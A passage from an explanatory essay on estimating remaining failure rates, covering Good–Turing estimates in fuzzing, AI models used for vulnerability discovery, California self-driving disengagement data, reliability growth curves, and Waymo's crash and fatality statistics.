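- After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimate had dropped to 0.76 in a million, or one new path every 1.3 million inputs.

No input had crashed the library. The first crash would be a new discovery, so Böhme correctly argues that the discovery probability is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. But the zero-failure rule gives a tighter limit here. If the inputs were independent trials, 124.8 million without a crash would put the crash rate below 0.024 in a million with 95% confidence, about 32 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing estimator is more useful once testers have seen failures, because the zero-failure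 rule no longer applies.

If a million test trials reveal 39 failure modes, 12 of which occur only once, the estimated discovery probability (the chance that the next trial reveals a new failure mode) is 12 in a million. If engineers fix all 39 modes without breaking anything, this is also the estimated residual failure rate.

How far off might it be? Böhme cites a general result that the mean squared error is below 1/n. For a million trials, that allows a typical error of up to 1,000 in a million, which is useless beside an estimate of 12. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, proved a more useful bound that depends on the observed counts. If K is the number of distinct outcomes, the true discovery probability exceeds

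f₁/n + (1/n) · [√(6K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ)]

only rarely. This limit and a matching lower one hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For 95% confidence δ is 0.0125, and the upper limit in the example is 66 in a million, more than five times the estimate. With a hundred times as many trials, outcomes and single occurrences, the estimate would still be 12 in a million but the upper limit would drop to 15.5. (The proof treats the number of trials as slightly random, which makes little practical difference for large tests.)

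### Heavy tails make the estimate more reliable

A heavy tail of rare failure modes makes a system hard to repair, but it helps the Good–Turing estimator. Ben-Hamou and colleagues showed that when the rates follow a power law with a between 0 and 1, the ratio of the estimate to the true discovery probability approaches 1 as trials accumulate. At any moment, many rare modes have occurred exactly once and many similar ones have not yet occurred, so the first group provides a good estimate of how likely the next trial is to reveal a mode from the second.

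With a light tail, the few failure modes that matter may all be missing from the record. In the earlier example, a program has seven faults with rates of one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on. After 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that the fault with a rate of one in a thousand has not appeared. Usually no other fault has appeared exactly once, so in about a third of campaigns the estimate is zero while the residual failure rate is above one in a thousand. Ben-Hamou and colleagues cite a proof that when rates form a geometric sequence like this one, such errors can keep occurring however long the test runs.

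Even under a power law, the accuracy can improve slowly. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives a convergence rate of about n^(−a/2), where n is the number of trials. Halving the relative error therefore takes 16 times as many trials when a = 0.5 and about five times as many when a = 0.9. No estimator achieves relative accuracy for every possible set of rates, so some assumption about the tail is necessary. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) extends both findings to trials that can show several things at once, such as a drive that reveals two separate faults.

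The same counts can be used to estimate a, because Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that under a power law, the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of distinct things seen approaches a. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, this ratio was 447/4,944, or 0.09, after 12 hours and about 0.02 after 24. Even if a were 0, the number of paths seen exactly once should have stayed roughly constant, but it fell by almost four-fifths. The fuzzer was running out of new paths much faster than it would under a power law.

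More paths remained than the estimates suggested, though. A related formula estimates how many are left from the number seen once and the number seen twice. After 24 hours, it gave a total of about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

One likely reason is that this fuzzer adapts during the campaign. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and modifies it further, so the chance of reaching neighbouring code rises and the trials no longer come from one fixed distribution. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that the standard estimators then systematically and substantially understate the risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

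Counting pieces of code can cause the opposite error. The first input to enter a function may run fifty new lines, which all count as seen once although they record a single discovery. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, corrected for such clusters on real software and cut the median error to a fifth. A tester who waited for the uncorrected estimate to fall below a threshold would have tested for seven times longer.

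### A new tester finds different bugs

In fuzzing, the rate of a failure mode depends on how the tester chooses inputs. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with the right four bytes, and one in a thousand files that pass this check triggers a bug. Random bytes pass the check once in 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand inputs a second, a fuzzer that writes random bytes would take about 136 years on average to trigger the bug, while one programmed with the file format would take one second.

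The first fuzzer's discovery probability could therefore be almost zero while the program still contained a bug that other methods would easily find. Böhme makes the same point about ecology, where a net does not catch species smaller than its mesh. The estimate covers only what the same fuzzer would find with more time. Böhme and Falk's hundredfold increase in machines likewise applies only to an attacker who uses the defender's fuzzer, and an attacker with a better one could avoid most of that increase.

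Bug bounties provide some evidence that people differ in the same way. Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of finding a k-th bug falls as k^−1.85 within one programme but only as k^−1.05 across all programmes. A researcher is thus about 71 times less likely to find a tenth bug than a first within one programme, but only 11 times less likely across programmes. They conclude that each researcher runs out of bugs that their particular skills can find, and then does better by moving on. Researchers may also leave because new programmes offer easier money, which would produce a similar pattern. Programmes with twice as many researchers had 2.1 times as many bugs, although software with more bugs probably attracts more researchers.

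Chance largely determines which very rare bugs turn up first, so two testers' results can differ through luck alone. The 2016 researchers simulated a contest between a software company and an attacker with the same fuzzer and one thirtieth of the computing power. With the rates estimated for ffmpeg, the attacker still found, on average, two bugs that the company had missed.

AI models became a new way to test heavily fuzzed software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. A language model can read source code and reason about what would break it, so it can find flaws that random inputs would almost never trigger. Outside tests suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs, according to Axios's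 *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reported that Mythos Preview had found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing in under three weeks.

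The surge has two possible explanations, with different consequences for testing. The models may find flaws that older methods almost never reached, in which case the old discovery curves revealed little about the remaining risk. Or organisations may simply have searched much harder. Anthropic's programme for securing critical software included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI cites a startup's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

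Several AI scanners had examined the code of the data-transfer tool curl before Mythos Preview did. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This suggests that the large gain came from using AI models at all, and that a stronger model adds less where earlier ones have already searched. But curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs and may have had few flaws left to find. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give a fuzzer, an older model and a newer model the same budget on the same code, then check which of the models' discoveries the fuzzer could have made at all.

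## California road tests: disengagements and rare surprises

Testing on public roads is much slower than fuzzing. A fuzzer can try a thousand inputs in the second a car in city traffic takes to cover about ten metres, and engineers can't retest a repaired car in exactly the same traffic. Much of the public data comes from California, where from 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads to report their *disengagements*, events in which a test vehicle hands control to its human driver or the driver takes it. At several companies, disengagements became rarer as the miles added up. A heavy tail of failure modes can produce this kind of slow decline, but so can several other causes.

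### What the reports record

Companies had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take over. They gave the date, place and cause of each, and each car's monthly mileage. The reports exclude simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. A company's most mature cars can therefore drop out of the reports once they enter commercial service. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the DMV reported more than 9 million test miles for December 2024 to November 2025. It added that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

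Disengagement counts are hard to compare partly because each company interprets "failure" and "safe" for itself. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports one accident for every 18 disengagements at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, and one for every 572 at Delphi, a parts maker. Delphi's figure rests on a single accident, but a gap that wide suggests the companies were counting different things. Bosch and GM Cruise labelled all their disengagements as planned tests. Some companies also test at night, in bad weather or in crowded city centres, while others choose easier conditions.

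Even one company's figures are hard to compare from year to year. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro's cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Disengagements rose from 103 to 244 on fewer miles, so chance can't explain the drop. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more cautious, but we can't tell which from the totals.

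California's DMV dropped the disengagement measure in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with safety. Companies that test with a human driver must report a takeover only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies that run driverless tests must report vehicles that become immobilised. The DMV set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting (California DMV, 2026).

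The change removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some of the failures that matter most here. If a car confidently misreads a strange scene and the driver takes over as a precaution, the company might not report it, because the car has not obviously malfunctioned. The rules do add one measure that doesn't depend on the company's judgement. Companies must report every time a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. None of the new series directly continues the old one, so anyone who wants a long growth curve has to start again.

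According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars commercially. By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. Heavy trucks must complete ten times as many miles, which without a failure would show a rate below one in about 167,000 miles.

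### A million miles of early tests

Banerjee and colleagues analysed the first 26 months of reports, from September 2014 to November 2016. The data covered 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The table shows miles per disengagement for the six companies with usable figures in both annual releases, calculated from their totals.

| Company | First release | Second release |
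|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,244 | 5,170 |
| Nissan | 14 | 141 |
| GM Cruise | 2.1 | 65 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Delphi | 41 | 19 |
| Bosch | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Three companies improved a lot, one hardly changed, and two got worse. Banerjee and colleagues pooled the companies' data and plotted disengagements per mile against cumulative miles on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.87, which taken at face value indicates a power law.

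Most of that line could come from differences between companies. Waymo drove 95% of the miles, while Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together accounted for 64% of the disengagements but only 0.4% of the miles. A plot that puts Waymo at one end and these two at the other will slope steeply downwards even if no company improves. The separate lines that Banerjee and colleagues fitted for each company are better evidence of learning. The researchers noticed that companies with high disengagement rates seemed to improve faster over the same distance, and suggested that early testing had removed the easy faults. That fits a model in which testers find common failure modes first, whatever the distribution of failure rates.

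Changes in driver behavior could also have lowered the rate. Waymo's test drivers started about half of its disengagements. Their reaction times rose slightly with the miles driven (a correlation of 0.19), which Banerjee and colleagues interpret as declining alertness. Drivers who grow used to a car may also take over less readily, making disengagements rarer without any change in the software. The correlation is weak, so driver behavior probably explains only a small part of a fourfold improvement.

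Banerjee and colleagues described reaction times with a long-tailed variant of the Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that engineers often use for lifetimes. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which the researchers suspected was an error. They fitted exponential distributions to the speeds of the vehicles in collisions, more than 80% of which happened at a relative speed below 10 miles per hour. They did not fit a distribution to the rates of separate failure modes.

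The disengagement reports would make it difficult to estimate the rate exponent a. A researcher would need to know whether two overlooked cyclists were examples of the same failure mode or two different ones, and a description such as "the AV didn't see the lead vehicle" doesn't give enough detail to tell. Banerjee and colleagues used software to sort the companies' descriptions under about ten labels, such as "planner" and "recognition system", and attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning, but one label may cover a single failure mode or thousands.

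### Power-law growth without a power law of failure modes

Reliability engineers have a standard model for records like these. In the *Crow–AMSAA process*, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he worked, the expected number of failures in the first t miles is

N(t) = ηt^β,

so the failure rate at mile t is ηβt^(β−1). The constant η sets the scale. If β is 1 the rate stays constant, if β is above 1 the system is getting worse, and if β is 0.5 the rate halves each time the total mileage quadruples. Failures arrive at random at this changing rate.

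As with fuzzing, if the rate exponent a is between 0 and 1, the number of failure modes found grows as t^a. If engineers also remove each mode for good when it first appears, the record of failures is a Crow–AMSAA process with β = a. Without that assumption, a β fitted to the disengagements may not equal a.

But a car with only one failure mode can produce the same curve. Suppose it sometimes overlooks cyclists at dusk, and engineers keep retraining it so that the rate of this failure halves whenever total mileage quadruples. Its record will have β = 0.5 without any spread of rates across failure modes. Conversely, a car whose failure modes have rates that follow a perfect power law will have β = 1 if nobody repairs anything.

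Waymo's early record shows how fragile the estimate can be. Its 341 disengagements in the first 424,332 miles and 464 in the first 1,060,200 give β = 0.34, but a curve with two adjustable constants can fit any two such points, so this fit doesn't test the model. The count also leaves out earlier driving, since the project had been on public roads since 2009. If it had already covered just 100,000 miles, the disengagement rate on a Crow–AMSAA curve counted from the true start could fall by at most a factor of 3.1 between the first 424,332 counted miles and the next 635,868, whatever the value of β, but the actual rate fell by a factor of 4.2.

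### Growth curves for four companies

Later reports gave exact dates, which allow more careful analysis. Min, Hong and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled each car's disengagements as random events whose rate depends on its daily mileage and on a curve shared by the whole fleet. For that curve they compared three formulas from software engineering and a spline, which joins smooth pieces and can follow almost any shape, but they did not try the Crow–AMSAA curve.

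The Musa–Okumoto formula approaches the k/t law of software testing in the long run. The Gompertz and Weibull formulas cap the total number of disengagements, so under them disengagements eventually stop even if the cars keep driving.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Best of the three formulas | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | Gompertz | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
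| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | Gompertz | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | Weibull | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | Musa–Okumoto | constant at 0.6 |

Min and colleagues chose between the formulas with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for closer fits and rises by two points for each adjustable parameter. Lower is better, and statisticians usually ignore gaps smaller than about two. Gompertz beat Musa–Okumoto by 0.08 for Waymo and won by 3.9 for Cruise, which is moderate evidence. For Pony AI, Weibull beat Musa–Okumoto by 1.1. The Musa–Okumoto fit for Zoox had flattened into a constant rate, so it won mainly because it has one fewer parameter.

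Despite a gap of only 0.08, the two curves give very different forecasts. With the values that Min and colleagues estimated for Waymo, the Gompertz curve predicts that the disengagement rate will fall by a factor of about 1,100 in the eight years after the data end. A Musa–Okumoto curve can fall by at most a factor of five over the same period. Two years of data from the company with the most miles were not enough to distinguish a supply of failures that can run out from one that dwindles as 1/t.

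None of the formulas fits very well. The spline beat the best of them by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, because the real rates rose and fell in ways the formulas' smooth curves miss. Pony AI's steep improvement depends heavily on its first 200 days, when two cars with little mileage accounted for every event. The curves also model the rate as a function of days. If improvement comes from finding and fixing failure modes, the rate should depend on miles driven, and a company that doubles its fleet should improve faster per day.

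After adjusting for mileage, Min and colleagues found no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others. This supports pooling miles across cars in the same fleet, though the data span two years and many software versions.

Newer road tests can be much smaller. A field test in 2026 recorded 30 disengagements in 236 km, or one every 7.9 km. If the events were independent, the 95% interval runs from one every 5.5 km to one every 11.7 km, so a short drive can measure a high overall rate quite well. But it provides almost no information about rare failures, because a failure mode that occurs once in 10,000 km had only about a 2% chance of appearing in this test.

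### Koopman's two examples

The best-known argument that driving has a heavy tail of failures is a calculation in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk (Koopman, 2018). Koopman supposed that a developer wants to show that critical mishaps happen less than once in 100 million miles. Allowing for statistical confidence, he estimated that the test would take a billion miles, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in California in 2025, and at that rate the test would take 300 years, although driverless taxi fleets have since covered hundreds of millions of miles. Koopman then asked how much safer the car would be after the test.

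Both of his examples begin with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind appears about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises by just 1%, to 1.01 million miles.

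Neither example contains a power law, because the surprises within each one all occur at the same rate. The second example requires only a very large number of rare failure modes. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues only that such a distribution could defeat a process of driving until something fails and then fixing it.

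A power law would give results between his two extremes. The table uses his starting rate of one surprise per million miles and his billion miles of testing, and assumes perfect repairs. In the power-law rows, no single kind of surprise occurs more often than once per 10 million miles.

| How surprises are distributed | Average miles per surprise after testing |
|---|---|
| 100 kinds, equally common | 22 billion |
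| Power law, a = 0 | 100 million |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 11 million |
| Power law, a = 0.9 | 1.7 million |
| 100,000 kinds, equally common | 1.01 million |

A tester who learns that failures follow a power law still needs to know the exponent to tell whether the billion miles will make the car a hundred times safer or less than twice as safe.

A developer can tell which of Koopman's two examples a car fits well before driving the full billion miles. Suppose the engineers log surprises without fixing them. After 100 million miles, they will have seen about 100 surprises in either case. If there are 100 kinds in all, only about 63 different kinds will have appeared. If there are 100,000, there is a 95% chance that none will have repeated. The Good–Turing estimator uses the same information to estimate how often new kinds will appear. After a billion miles in the second example, about 990 kinds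 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated rate of new kinds is 0.99 per million miles. Fixing every kind seen by then would barely reduce the rate of surprises.

This works only if they can decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and that depends on how many other surprises a repair fixes. If retraining on one surprise also fixes 999 related ones, the 100,000 kinds behave as 100 groups, each with a combined rate of one in 100 million miles, and the hopeless example becomes the easy one. If each repair fixes only 99 others, the distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 2.7 million after the billion miles. Koopman's pessimistic example assumes that repairs don't generalise at all. For a system that learns from examples, the argument depends mainly on how well repairs generalise, which can't be determined from disengagement counts.

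### A shifted power law in driving behaviour

Some direct evidence of heavy tails on the road comes from how people and cars behave. Research from 2025 found that driving behaviour fits a *shifted power law*, in which the density of a quantity x is proportional to

(x + c)^−α

for some constant c. When x is much smaller than c, the density is nearly flat. Only when x is much larger does the curve approach an ordinary power law. On logarithmic axes its slope is half of α at x = c and reaches 91% of α at x = 10c. The extra constant makes the formula easier to fit, and it also moves the straight part of the curve further out. By the rule of thumb of two orders of magnitude, convincing evidence for the power-law part would need data up to about 1,000c.

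If the fit holds in the tail, simulators that model traffic with exponential or bell-shaped distributions will produce too few of the violent manoeuvres that a car will eventually meet, which is a good reason for developers to change them.

We can infer little about failure modes from the fit. If x is how hard the driver ahead brakes, a car could handle all braking correctly, or it could fail whenever the braking exceeds some threshold. In the second case, the heavy tail makes a single failure mode more frequent, and one repair might eliminate that failure mode.

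Even if the frequencies of different kinds of situation follow a power law, the car's failure rates need not follow the same one. If the exponent for situations is 0.4 and the car has the same small chance of failing in each kind, its failure rates have the same exponent, so a = 0.4. But the car has probably had less training on rare situations. If it is ten times as likely to fail in a situation that is a hundred times as rare, a rises to 0.8, and much more of the risk lies in failures that testing can't reach. If it fails only at hand-held stop signs, there is no tail of failure modes. To link behaviour to risk, researchers would have to measure how often the car fails in situations of each frequency, but they lack the data to do this for rare ones.

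### Remote assistance

By 2026 Koopman had concluded that training would probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a worker holding up a portable one, but the car should drive on after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second. Such combinations are practically endless. His definition also makes every mistake a car makes an edge case, unless an equipment defect caused it. A list of such mistakes therefore can't show that the tail is heavy, and he offers no measured distribution.

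Koopman's remedy, which robotaxi companies already use, is human help. When the car's software has low confidence, it requests help from a *remote assistant*, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests what to do. Koopman argues that outside tightly limited conditions, robotaxis are not currently viable without such help, and that companies should treat it as critical to safety.

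This approach suits a system with a heavy tail because nobody has to foresee the surprise. If the car recognises 90% of surprises in time and the assistant resolves 90% of those, 81% do no harm, and the rate of unsafe surprises falls about fivefold. This holds whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. In Koopman's second example, such an assistant would achieve far more than a billion miles of testing would. To cut the rate a hundredfold, though, the product of the two fractions must reach 99%.

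Koopman names four conditions for remote assistance to work. The car must know when to ask for help, which is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must understand the scene, which may require seeing what happened before the call. There must be enough time and control to act, although understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds. Finally, the assistant must not make a dangerous mistake. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a red light is green, it is unreasonable to expect the car to correct the error before it drives into the junction. A power cut could confuse many cars at once, when there are too few assistants to help them all, so an average success rate measured on quiet days may be too optimistic.

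In January 2026, a remote human assistant's mistake let a Waymo robotaxi pass a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. One incident can't establish how often assistants err, but it shows that remote assistance can introduce failures that better recognition by the car would not have prevented.

Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that it may be hard to correct a recurring error in cars that learn driving as a single end-to-end task. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways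 after construction zone incidents*. School buses and construction zones are familiar hazards that any developer would think to test, so these cases are weak evidence for a long tail of unseen failure modes. They are stronger evidence that finding a failure mode doesn't guarantee its removal.

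## Driverless taxi crashes: what hundreds of millions of miles show

In California's road tests, a human driver could step in before most failures did any harm. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its crash record measures safety more directly. But serious crashes are rare, even among human drivers, which makes their rate hard to measure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to be compared with human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The table gives the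 report's results for deaths and for reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

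Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, because the relative error of a count x is roughly 1.96/√x. At human drivers' death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

The 11 billion miles apply to a car only slightly safer than human drivers. It takes fewer miles to show that a much safer car is safer than they are. Suppose a car passes if it has at most two deaths in 578 million miles. A car with the same death rate as human drivers would pass 5% of the time, while one with an 80% lower rate would pass 87% of the time.

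Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. At the time, Waymo was still Google's project and had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), it would have passed 275 million in early July. It drove these miles in service, so the public bore the risk while the evidence accumulated. Even at 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. Waymo's total combines all its software versions, so the current one may have driven far fewer miles.

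### Crashes by severity

As of late November 2026, Waymo's latest published figures run to the end of June and cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. They include every crash at that severity, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
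|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human figures toward the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It does not adjust the other two rows for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

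Both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's own record resembles the second rate, so comparing it with the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit such vehicles. If a robotaxi swerved and caused two other cars to collide, the crash would therefore not count.

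The measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles). Most of the gap comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Measured against the Los Angeles human rate, the San Francisco reduction would be 73%.

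Critics cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are few, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, a reduction close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

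The same reports included 50 such crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. These numbers can't be turned into crash rates, because federal rules do not require companies to report mileage and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

Empty trips and newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage. Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Human-driven cars are older on average, but in an insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than recent human-driven models, close to the 92% gap with all human-driven cars. Both comparisons still include drunk and drowsy drivers in the human average. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher benchmark,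 but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### A floor that can resemble a heavy tail

Waymo's crash rate per mile has fallen. Its cars had 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles counted, or 0.48 per million, and 46 in the next 200.2 million, or 0.23 per million. On a Crow–AMSAA curve this corresponds to a β of about 0.64, though the mix of cities changed over that period and Waymo sometimes revises its method.

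This decline is not a sound basis for estimating a rate exponent. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, which are only 48% below the human figure, while collisions at intersections are 96% below it. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but a car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, and fixing its software will not prevent many such crashes. As engineers remove the car's own failure modes, the crash rate approaches a minimum set by other people's driving. If the decline slows for this reason, the car can appear to have a long tail of rare failure modes even if it has very few left.

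### What three crashes can show

Through the end of March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark over 220.6 million miles, a reduction of 94%. That means about 50 were expected and 3 occurred, and a percentage based on so few crashes may seem fragile.

If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number has two limits:

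- The upper limit is the value at which three crashes or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. This is 8.8.
- The lower limit is the value at which three crashes or more would have only a 2.5% chance. This is 0.6.

Dividing by 50 gives a crash rate between 1.2% and 17.5% of the human rate, a reduction of about 82% to 99% if the benchmark is exact.

The benchmark is not exact, but a large error in it would not change the conclusion. If human drivers would have had 35 serious crashes instead of 50, the reduction would still be at least 75%. The benchmark would have to be almost six times too high for the data to be compatible with no improvement. By this measure, Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on these streets, though how much safer is still uncertain.

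The count also depends on how police classify injuries. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and treats the severity as unknown until it has the report. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The number of serious crashes implied by Waymo's Phoenix figures did not rise between March and June, so this crash appears not to be among the three. Adding it would lower the minimum reduction in the June data from 85% to 82%.

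The total has been three since Waymo published its figures for December 2025. The next 100 million miles added none, although human drivers would have had about 20. At Waymo's own earlier rate, there was a 17% chance of such a run, so it is not very surprising. The total may still rise. In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured. The Machine Record also lists a head-on collision with a speeding SUV in Los Angeles in September, in which the SUV's driver was reportedly seriously injured.

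### Deaths

Waymo's miles do not meet RAND's condition of no deaths. Hastings & Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, compiled by a law firm, lists a fatal high-speed collision of several vehicles in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its car was slowing for a right turn and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car struck him. That car's driver fled, and the Waymo was empty, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

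A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the June cut-off and outside the five areas in Waymo's figures. A car hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. There may be other deaths, because there is no complete official list.

Waymo vehicles were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the 95% upper bound on their fatal crash rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate. At the national rate, that mileage would produce three deaths on average. The Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be as low as a twelfth of the national rate or more than double it. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts deaths rather than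 vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Even if an assessor counted only deaths caused by the robotaxi, 271.3 million miles would be too few. Other drivers seem to have caused these deaths, so the assessor might find none to count and could then use the zero-failure rule to put the rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would also have to leave out deaths caused by someone else, and it would then fall below 1.09.

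### Whether the remaining crashes are more severe

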